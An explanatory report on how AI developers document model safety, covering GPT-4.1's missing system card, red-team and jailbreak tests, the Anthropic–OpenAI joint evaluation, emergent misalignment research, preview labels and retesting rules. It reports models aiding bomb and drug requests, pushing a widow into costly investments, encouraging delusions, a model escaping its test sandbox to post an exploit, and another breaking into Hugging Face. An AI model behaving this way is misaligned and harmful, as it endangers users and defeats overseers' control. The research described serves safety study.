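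Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the security company SplxAI, based his objection on how OpenAI marketed the model. He told CyberScoop that the distinction between frontier and fine-tuned models "makes sense from a consistency standpoint". But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, so he expected it to be widely used and thought OpenAI should have planned for that. He too left the claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model unchallenged, but denied that it settled whether the model needed a system card. None of the three critics, as quoted, tried to show that GPT-4.1 was a frontier model.

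### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On the day GPT-4.1 entered ChatGPT, OpenAI opened a web page with safety test scores for its models, including GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) explains that system cards describe a model at launch, while the Hub lets the company publish results "on an ongoing basis". VentureBeat reported GPT-4.1's scores, and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) gives the same figures for five of the seven tests below. Higher scores are better on every test, and the maximum is 1.

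| Test | What OpenAI checks | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals | Whether answers to requests for forbidden content are safe | 0.99 |
| Challenging refusals | The same, with harder requests | 0.86 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | Safety against tricks collected from human testers | 0.96 |
| StrongReject | Safety against the most effective tenth of known tricks for each request | 0.23 |
| System and user conflict | Whether the model obeys the system message when a user contradicts it | 0.71 |
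| SimpleQA | Accuracy on short factual questions, without web search | 0.40 |
| PersonQA | Accuracy on facts about people, without web search | 0.63 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safety training. A system message is the standing instruction that a business gives the model before users talk to it.)

GPT-4.1's two jailbreak scores, 0.96 and 0.23, look contradictory. VentureBeat took the 0.96 as a sign of better safety in ordinary use and the 0.23 as a more academic weakness. But the 0.23 is from StrongReject, a measure OpenAI designed to be severe. It counts only the attacks that work best on each request, which are the ones a determined attacker would look for. GPT-4.1 did worse on it than o3 and even GPT-4o mini. Readers want a safety report to include unflattering results like this, and OpenAI published this one a month after developers had started building on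 the model.

The Hub has one advantage over a system card, because OpenAI can update the Hub when a model or a test changes. But it covers only a subset of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI tells readers to consider the scores alongside its system cards and its Preparedness Framework assessments, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

A system card covers dangerous capabilities, how the company reached its decision, and what outside testers found, all of which these scores lack. OpenAI rated dangerous capabilities in the GPT-4.5 card, but none of the Hub's four groups of tests measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. In the *o3 and o4 mini system card*, OpenAI explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results of the dangerous-capability tests. In an entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more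 than 100 external testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tried out GPT-4o for months before its launch, and it refers readers to the GPT-4o card for details.

The Hub's tests also covered only text. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as exceptionally good at understanding images and as a basis for agents, but the Hub had no safety scores for either use.

### SplxAI's test of a finance chatbot

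Outsiders had started testing GPT-4.1 before the Hub existed. SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI products, published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) eight days after the model's launch. Its researchers wrote a system message for an imaginary financial adviser chatbot, with explicit rules that included not leaking passwords or discussing other subjects. They ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks in 11 categories against the chatbot, once with it running on GPT-4o and once on GPT-4.1.

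GPT-4.1 failed far more often than GPT-4o with the same system message. SplxAI's report gives the ratio as more than two to one in its summary and three to one in its body. The researchers then lightly edited the message to follow OpenAI's advice on writing instructions for GPT-4.1, and the results got worse. In this version the chatbot carried out nearly 30 percent of requests outside its intended purpose, compared with about 9 percent for GPT-4o. Finally they rewrote the message from scratch, which took four to five hours according to Jurinčić, and GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks.

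SplxAI attributes this to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally than GPT-4o. GPT-4o tends to infer that a finance chatbot should not write computer code, while GPT-4.1 needs an explicit rule, and nobody can write a rule for everything a chatbot should refuse. OpenAI's score of 0.71 for conflicts between system and user messages is consistent with this, though it comes from different prompts.

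The test has serious limits. It used one chatbot, SplxAI keeps the full list of attacks secret, and the company profits when businesses worry about such results. SplxAI did not run the final system message on GPT-4o, so readers cannot compare the two models' best results. CyberScoop's headline summary, that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely to "bypass security safeguards", makes the finding sound more dangerous than it was. SplxAI's examples include general trivia and unit conversion, which are harmless even if a bank may not want them from its chatbot.

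A system card would probably have disclosed part of this. OpenAI includes tests of conflicting instructions in its cards, so a reader could have compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o on the general problem before switching. A card would be unlikely to cover how one company's system message performs. OpenAI had already given some warning, despite SplxAI's complaint that the launch post did not mention any need to change system messages. In that post, OpenAI noted that GPT-4.1 "can be more literal" and recommended explicit, specific prompts.

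### The joint evaluation with Anthropic

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, ran a more informative test of GPT-4.1. In June and early July 2025, the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. For Anthropic, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and reported the results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They chose the four OpenAI models as a sample of the company's most widely used models. OpenAI (2025) described the same four as the models "powering ChatGPT at the time".

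In the main test, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained only to be helpful played the user and made up the setting, starting from 250 short scenario instructions. It could write the tested model's system message and press its requests over many turns. Another copy of Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, and in nearly all cases it had no information about which model it was scoring. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 conversations of 80 turns.

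GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o helped with plainly harmful requests more readily than the researchers had expected when the system message encouraged it. The requests included recipes for drugs and improvised bombs, and advice on planning terrorist attacks. A direct request was usually enough, though the simulated user sometimes had to try again or offer a thin excuse, such as research. In a less extreme case, GPT-4.1 agreed to move a 68-year-old retired widow, who had said she was worried about volatility, into risky investments that would roughly triple her fees. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more, and o3 was generally more cautious.

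The researchers also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were especially prone to encouraging users who seemed delusional. The models typically objected at first and suggested that users get help, but began encouraging them after a few turns.

Bowman and colleagues caution that both companies had switched off some of the external filters that normally block dangerous answers, so a real user might not have received them. They also note that the absolute scores depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of scenarios. The tests used a text format for tools that Anthropic had built for Claude, which caused errors in OpenAI's models, though the researchers doubt this affected the misuse results much. They judged no model to be "egregiously misaligned". Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but OpenAI saw the results before publication and did not dispute them. It replied that the misuse findings broadly matched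 its own priorities and that GPT-5, released earlier that month, was much better.

These findings are close to what a system card would report. Anthropic had introduced the same automated auditor in its system card for Claude 4, so at least one developer already published such results at launch. OpenAI's cards also cover requests for forbidden content. The Hub's score of 0.99 on standard refusals is consistent with Anthropic's result, since a model can refuse a plain request and still comply after a permissive system message and twenty turns of pressure. But a reader who saw only the Hub would have had little reason to suspect the problem. A GPT-4.1 card in April would probably not have covered the encouragement of delusions, because OpenAI wrote that it released its first public evaluations of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, with GPT-5.

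The results also partly support OpenAI's position. GPT-4o, which had a system card, behaved much like GPT-4.1 on misuse. This suggests that switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 added little misuse risk, and an addendum might have been enough to tell customers so.

### Misalignment after fine-tuning

Researchers have also studied what happens to GPT-4.1 when customers train it further. In February 2025, Owain Evans and his collaborators had described an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, for example that AIs should enslave humans. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a stated reason.

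In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published nine days after GPT-4.1's release, Evans (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o after the same training. The results were early and unpublished at the time, but later work confirms that GPT-4.1 is susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares the original GPT-4.1 with one version fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code, using eight open-ended questions, each answered 30 times. After fine-tuning on insecure code, alignment fell in GPT-4.1 and the three other models tested.

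The effect can be hard to notice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed the insecure code with examples of good behaviour. GPT-4.1 then gave more misaligned answers when the system message was about coding, and the rate rose with the share of insecure code. In the same experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned in standard tests whatever the mixture. A business that fine-tuned a model on partly flawed code and checked it only with ordinary questions could miss the problem.

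The misaligned answers come from versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, so they do not show that the model was unsafe as released. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, across open models from four families, those that started out better aligned lost more alignment during insecure fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.60). A large drop may therefore partly reflect a good starting point, or a model that changes easily under any training.

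A system card would probably not have contained this result. OpenAI excluded custom fine-tuning from its GPT-4 card, and the first paper on emergent misalignment came out only two months before GPT-4.1. But OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 through the API, and it could have run the published experiment on the model before release. Customers could not have inferred from the model's rank among OpenAI's products or its lack of new modalities that it was more susceptible to emergent misalignment than GPT-4o.

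## Preview, experimental and beta labels

OpenAI justified the missing GPT-4.1 card by the kind of model it was. Three weeks before that launch, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. Google justified the omission by calling the release "experimental", not by claiming that the model was too weak to need a report, and planned to publish a card when it launched the production version.

Developers use several labels of this kind, including "experimental", "preview", "research preview" and "beta", for versions that come out before the one they call "stable" or "generally available". The industry has no shared definition of any of them. A company that uses one may be telling customers something about:

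- how many people can use the model
- whether they pay for it
- the terms of access, for example whether anyone can sign up or only organisations the company has chosen
- whether the company still intends to change the weights
- what service it guarantees, such as high usage limits or notice before it switches the model off

Only some of the differences that a preview, experimental or beta label can signal matter much for safety. The number of users and the terms of access affect how much harm a flawed model can do and who can misuse it. If the weights are about to change, a safety report will go out of date sooner. Payment and service guarantees mainly help a business decide whether to build on the model, and a free model with no guarantees can do as much harm as a paid one.

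### Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called it Google's most intelligent model and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Programmers could use it in Google AI Studio, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. Google planned to announce prices and higher usage limits for "scaled production use" within weeks.

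Four days later Google opened the model to everyone who used the app, including free users. In *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*, Li quotes the company as saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". According to TIME, the app had hundreds of millions of free users.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led product management for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release. She said Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before its production launch, when Google would publish a model card. She added that Google had already run safety tests. By then, however, the release did not seem limited.

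| Date in 2025 | Release | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental version, for programmers and paying subscribers | None |
| 29 March | Same version, for all users of the Gemini app | None |
| 16 April | Same version, by now also called a preview | Short model card |
| 28 April | No new release | Card updated with 17 pages that include tests of dangerous capabilities |
| 6 May | New preview version, 05-06 | Card updated on 9 May |
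| 17 June | A third preview version, 06-05, becomes generally available | Technical report the same month |

In April, Google changed the label on Gemini 2.5 Pro from "experimental" to "preview" without changing the model. Google explained in a footnote to the May update of the model card that the version it had been calling "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was the experimental version of 25 March.

The April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most important safety finding about the model, which was that the March version had reached Google's alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. In the card, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Google sets its alert thresholds well below the capability levels that its safety framework treats as critical. The March version, which Google gave to all its users without a report, reached none of those critical levels. But Google concluded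 that one of its models might reach the critical level for cyberattacks in the foreseeable future, and it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

When the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, developers who requested the March version by name received the new one instead. Google's developer announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, said they did not need to do anything. Google repeated some of its cybersecurity tests on the new version and checked it for child safety, but relied on the March results for biological weapons, AI research and deception. In one set of hacking challenges, the May version solved 13 of the 28 medium ones and the March version solved 11. Both solved 4 of the 12 hard ones.

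On 17 June, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5*, a post for developers, that the stable model had "no changes from the 06-05 preview". The stable version of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was also identical to its preview of 20 May. The change was in Google's service, which now gave customers a lasting version to rely on for their own products. Doshi (2025) reports in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* that several companies had already been using the latest versions in production for weeks.

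Google also published its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), in June, about twelve weeks after the first release. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard hacking challenges, two more than in the May card. Part of the increase may come from the number of attempts, which varied between runs. The report also describes tests by independent outside groups. These groups mainly tested the 05-06 preview, which they could access for several weeks, and did not test the final candidate, which Google called finished. The public therefore had the March version for six weeks before the main outside tests could start.

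### A report that may never fall due

In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said that it publishes a detailed technical report "once per model family's release" and that the next one would follow when the 2.5 series was generally available. Google alone decides when a model becomes generally available, so it also decides when the report is due. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the wait was twelve weeks, but a company can also leave a model at the experimental stage permanently.

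Google DeepMind's public list of model cards includes Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but not 2.0 Pro. In a footnote, the company explains that "Gemini 2.0 Pro was released as an experimental model only", which it evidently considers sufficient reason for the omission.

Google still considered 2.0 Pro important enough for its external testing programme, which it reserves for its most capable models with the largest jumps in ability. In the 2.0 and 2.5 generations, it chose only 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. A few results for 2.0 Pro later appeared as comparison figures in the documents on its successor, so they were not available while 2.0 Pro was Google's newest large model.

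There's no sign that Google kept 2.0 Pro experimental to avoid writing a model card. It may have had a better model ready a few weeks later. But whatever the motive, the policy allows a model to attract users, go through outside testing and be replaced without its report ever being late.

### Did Google break its promises?

Critics answered Google by pointing to the pledges it had signed. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly fell under the White House commitments of July 2023, which cover models beyond the industry's frontier. Google's own claims of a benchmark lead make that hard to dispute. The commitments also make no exception for experimental releases.

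The day after the card appeared, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google can defend this denial because the White House text requires a report but sets no deadline, so the company could argue that a report three weeks or three months after launch still fulfils the promise. The critics' best reply is that a late report defeats the purpose of the pledge, because it cannot help the millions of people who have already started using a model decide whether to use it.

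Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the card's thin results might mean that Google had not finished testing before release, or that it had finished but adopted a new policy of withholding results. The card's statement about general availability supports the second explanation, at least for the detailed report. The first remains possible because the pre-release tests that Google's spokesperson had mentioned were development and assurance evaluations, which the card describes separately from the tests for dangerous capabilities. According to the card, results from Gemini 2.0 had also given Google confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, so Google may have released 2.5 partly because of its predecessor's tests.

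In *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, which the campaign group PauseAI UK published on 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the commitments it made in Seoul in 2024. Three more have signed since. They rejected the experimental label and argued that a company has deployed a frontier system once the public can use it online. They asked the company to define deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and to name the governments and outside groups that test each model, with dates.

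PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, separates two accusations that the letter combines. It argues that Google violated only "the spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because the first safety report came late and left out external testing. It accuses Google of explicitly violating a different promise, to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. The paper seems right to treat the second as the clearer violation. The Seoul signatories promised to assess models before deployment, which Google maintained it had done, and they promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But in April Google had declined to answer direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

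Google partly remedied that in August, when it told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute and with outside groups including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after its 25 March release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a spokesperson repeated that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Neither article quotes a reply to the request for a definition of deployment, and the rest of the disagreement depends on that definition.

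### Beta Groks and a restricted Claude

Other developers' labels also don't reliably indicate whether a report exists. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a research preview and published a full system card at launch. When it released its Deep Research tool in February 2025, it said it had tested the tool rigorously but didn't publish a safety report until 22 days later, according to TIME. Google also took 22 days to publish its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

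xAI has used the word "beta" for models that were plainly competing with finished ones. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, includes "Grok 3 Beta" in its benchmark comparison, next to OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. xAI's documentation seems to have depended more on the date than on the label. TIME reported at the end of August 2025 that xAI had not yet released any safety report for Grok 4, which had come out in July. (xAI's card for that model carries the date 20 August, so it was at least six weeks late.) By December Mamirov and colleagues were able to review documentation for Grok 4.1, which concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks. The card for Grok 4.20 followed in April 2026.

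In contrast to Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had narrow access and extensive documentation, including a 244-page system card. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, for defensive security work only. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

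In this case "preview" mainly described who could use the model, and Anthropic restricted access because of what the model could do. In a test on known vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also disclosed in the card that an earlier version had escaped from a secured test environment during internal use, gained internet access and posted details of its exploit on public websites. Anthropic found such behaviour rarer in the final version than in older models, but warned partners not to leave the model unsupervised where its actions could be hard to reverse. Even a small group of partners would want to know this before using the model on their own systems.

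### "Deploy" in California and "placing on the market" in the EU

Under California's statute, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Price, number of users and product label don't affect whether a release counts as deployment. The only exclusion is for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. A developer must publish its transparency report before or at the same time as deployment, so a report published 22 days after deployment would be late.

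Whether a free public preview falls under the exclusion depends on its primary purpose. A company could argue, along Doshi's lines, that it releases experimental models to collect feedback and improve them, which is a kind of development. That argument would be weak for a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, because nearly everyone who opened the app wanted help with a task, and Google said it widened the rollout to get the model to more people quickly. The exclusion fits a security firm or a government institute that receives a model to test it. If every release that yields useful feedback were exempt, hardly any release would count as deployment, since companies learn from users of finished products too.

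Some cases in between are harder. Suppose a developer invites 500 volunteers to use a model free for a month, asks each for a weekly report on its errors, and then withdraws it. The volunteers are using the model, but the developer would have a good argument that it gave them access mainly for evaluation. That argument would be much weaker if the programme were open to anyone who ticked a box agreeing to give feedback. The statute doesn't set a number of users above which access no longer counts as mainly for evaluation.

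The EU's AI Act attaches duties to "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A free preview from a company that sells AI services would therefore almost certainly count if people in the EU could use it. Because the definition refers to the first supply, the duties would start with the preview, and general availability of the same model three months later would not count as a new placing on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development, but only before a model is on the market.

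Claude Mythos Preview would probably be covered by both the EU and California laws, despite having few users. California's exclusion for model evaluation would not apply, because the partners received the model to find flaws in their own software. The EU's definition has no minimum number of customers, though at least one would have to be in the EU. Neither law applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which was released before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and California's law took effect in January 2026.

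These definitions are close to what the British lawmakers asked for but go further in one respect. The lawmakers wanted deployment to start with public access, while either law can apply to a model that only a few dozen organisations can use. However, the EU's documentation duties are mostly owed to regulators and business customers, so an earlier start does not necessarily give the public any documentation.

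### Whether early releases need less documentation

A company can make a reasonable case for documenting early releases more lightly. Users find problems that its own testers miss, and waiting for full documentation delays those discoveries. The weights will soon change, so a thorough report would soon be out of date. If few people have access, less can go wrong.

User feedback helped Google improve Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that doesn't justify withholding safety results. The May version made fewer errors when calling outside software tools, a problem developers had complained about. But Doshi said that Google had run its safety tests before the experimental release. Publishing the results would not have reduced the feedback, and might have shown users where to look for faults. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, objected to involving the public in experiments at all.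 He compared it to a car manufacturer asking drivers to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison is unfair for a chatbot used mostly to write emails, but less so for a model that has just triggered its developer's warning about cyberattack risk.

Unfinished weights are a better reason for not publishing a long report, at least for the March version. Google replaced that version after six weeks, so part of the report would have gone out of date. In May, though, Google updated a card within three days of a new version by repeating the tests most likely to have changed and marking the rest as carried over. The argument doesn't apply to the June preview, because its weights were final. A customer could not have told from the word "preview" whether a model's weights were final.

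Limited access is the weakest of the three reasons in Google's case, since the limits on Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted four days in the app. Where access is narrow, as with Mythos Preview, fewer people can misuse the model. It can still harm those who have it, and they may run power grids or payment systems. Mythos Preview's users include a bank and the developers of several operating systems. A short card might be enough for a weak model that a few hundred testers try for a month. But it would be acceptable because the model is weak and has few testers, and a company could say so without calling the model "experimental".

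### Google's practice since Gemini 3

Google has since become much quicker to publish model cards. It launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025, and its public list gives the same date for the model's card. The list shows when each card was last published or updated, so this one must have been published by launch day. Google had not done this for Gemini 2.5 Pro eight months earlier. Mamirov and colleagues found detailed sections on safety evaluations and frontier safety in the Gemini 3 documentation.

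The same reasoning applies to Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose launch and card both date from 2 September 2026, but not to Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced Argon on 30 September, and its card is dated 13 October, which could mean either that the card was delayed by two weeks or that it was there from the start and later revised. Google DeepMind has offered Argon to paying subscribers and says it put safeguards in place before broad availability, including a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it mid-task.

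The list's newest entry is dated 5 November 2026, and Gemini 2.0 Pro still has only its footnote. Google's recent model cards show that a company can document a preview on the day of its release, but publishing them does not commit Google to doing the same for the next model it calls experimental.

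## How company safety frameworks define the change that calls for new evaluation

Even a developer that publishes a card with every launch has to decide whether each new version needs new tests, and developers set out rules for this in their safety frameworks. Applying these rules requires a measure of how much a model has changed from an earlier baseline. Anthropic used a numerical measure until February 2026, when it replaced the number with regular reports and a judgment about capability. OpenAI uses phrases such as "unexpectedly significant" and has an internal committee decide unclear cases.

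### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, has the clearest rule about when to test again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses testing to determine whether a model is close to a "Capability Threshold", a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

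Anthropic tested in two stages. In a preliminary assessment, it checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that description if at least one of these conditions held:

- It had improved on automated tests in risky fields by an amount equivalent to a fourfold increase in "effective compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of getting more out of a model had accumulated.

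If neither condition held, "no further testing is necessary", although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment. For that assessment, Anthropic had to identify how people might use the model to cause a catastrophe and test whether the model had the skills they would need. It tested versions without safety training because refusals can hide what a model can do. It also had to forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of testing.

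The six-month condition could apply to a model whose weights had not changed. Anthropic counted better prompting and better agent software among the improvements, and it ran preliminary assessments on both new and existing models. It measured these improvements in calendar time because it could not measure their effect directly.

Comparing a new model with the last comprehensively assessed one also prevented a company from avoiding tests by improving a model in small steps. Suppose three updates are each equivalent to a 1.7-fold increase in effective compute. None would come near the fourfold threshold if compared only with the version before it, but the third would bring the total increase since the last assessment to 4.9-fold, so Anthropic would have had to run a new comprehensive assessment.

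The interval was originally three months, and Anthropic extended it to six in October 2024. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and explains that the delay allowed better work. Teams on the three-month schedule had been prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones.

Anthropic had also wanted a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous threshold. With a reliable buffer of that size, testing at every fourfold increase would ensure that no model crossed the threshold between tests. But Anthropic could not confidently predict the distance to a threshold, and it replaced the buffer with informal forecasts in the same revision. The fourfold rule gave less assurance after that. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a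 fourfold increase.

### Effective compute

Training compute, as used in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, is a count of operations. Effective compute also accounts for improvements in training methods. A developer estimates it by asking how much more compute the old model would have needed, with the old methods, to perform as well as the new one.

To answer that question, the developer needs to know how test scores rise with compute. If each doubling of compute adds a constant number of points, the calculation is:

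increase in effective compute = 2^(gain in score ÷ points per doubling)

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical flagship model K trains a successor, K2. The developer knows from earlier models that doubling the compute adds about 6 points on both its coding and science tests. K scored 60 on each. K2 scores 75 on coding and 63 on science.

| | Gain in score | Doublings | Increase in effective compute |
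|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 15 | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Science only | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| Average, equal weights | 9 | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Average, coding weighted at three quarters | 12 | 2 | 4.0 times |

With equal weights, K2 falls well short of the fourfold threshold and does not need a comprehensive assessment. If the developer gives coding three quarters of the weight, K2 reaches the threshold exactly. Whether the developer has to test K2 therefore depends on the weights it chooses. In the equal-weights case, if training K2 took twice as many operations as training K, better methods account for the remaining factor of 1.4.

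Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of this kind, covering subjects such as coding and science, but did not state the weights in the policy. It called the method "an open research question" and reserved the right to replace it with another metric.

The same policy contains figures that show how often the fourfold rule would have applied. Anthropic estimated that the compute used for frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year from about 2018 to May 2024, and that better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 11.8 times a year, which reaches fourfold in a little under seven months. A developer that kept up with the industry would therefore have met the compute condition about as often as the six-month one. (Anthropic informally estimated a further factor of 3 a year for post-training, which it handled through the calendar.)

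### Risk Reports

Anthropic had begun to depart from the fourfold rule before it rewrote the policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. It published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Anthropic said it had concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It wrote the sabotage report to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

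Two weeks later Anthropic released version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the fourfold rule or the six-month rule. Anthropic instead promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and notes that, unlike system cards, these reports "will not be published with each new model release".

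A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public on a given date, along with internal models it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic has to give test results and describe its safeguards. It also has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which a system card need not do. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

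Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days if it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose risks of serious misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has publicly analysed.

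A model that does not meet the "significantly more capable" standard can go about seven months after release before a Risk Report covers it. The date a report covers may be up to 30 days before publication, so the report would miss a model released the day after that date, and the next report may come six months after the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an example of the kind of model this could affect. Anthropic released it after the stronger Opus 4.6, for which it had already published a system card and the sabotage report. If the current wording had applied then, Sonnet 4.6 would probably not have needed its own analysis before the next Risk Report.

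Anthropic would normally publish a system card in the meantime, but its current policy, version 3.4, does not promise one. Version 2.2 listed "model cards for significant new models" among the company's basic safeguards. In version 3.4, Anthropic mentions system cards several times, but only as documents it already produces. A customer who wants to know whether the next small update will come with a card has to rely on Anthropic's past practice, or on the law where it applies.

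### OpenAI's covered deployments

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second version sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI documents its protections against such risks in a Safeguards Report.

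The framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. The starting point for comparison is therefore a document, where Anthropic's is a model. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments it covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- an agent, even one used only internally, that substantially advances what AI systems can do
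- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the old reports are "no longer reasonably applicable"
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

Under the third example, OpenAI may need to evaluate a model again even if its weights have not changed. A customer who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals, so the safeguards that OpenAI tested may no longer work. Anthropic's fourfold rule would not have covered this case, because the model's scores would not have changed.

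The word "unexpectedly" excludes large improvements that OpenAI planned from the fourth example. If OpenAI trains an update specifically to improve its hacking skills and they improve as much as planned, the example doesn't apply. OpenAI might still have to evaluate the update under the general test of whether it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Someone who read only the example could conclude that planned improvements don't call for new evaluation.

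In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model it has distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This default is reasonable, since most small models made from a harmless large one will also be harmless. But the footnote contains no equivalent default for models made from one that has reached High, which are more likely to need safeguards.

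When it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes the final decision. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance. The group reviews the results and can ask for "deep dives", which may involve expert testers or laboratory studies.

OpenAI may soon change these rules. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It did so after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI found that Astra, another unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that these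 events had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards "across all stages of the training process".

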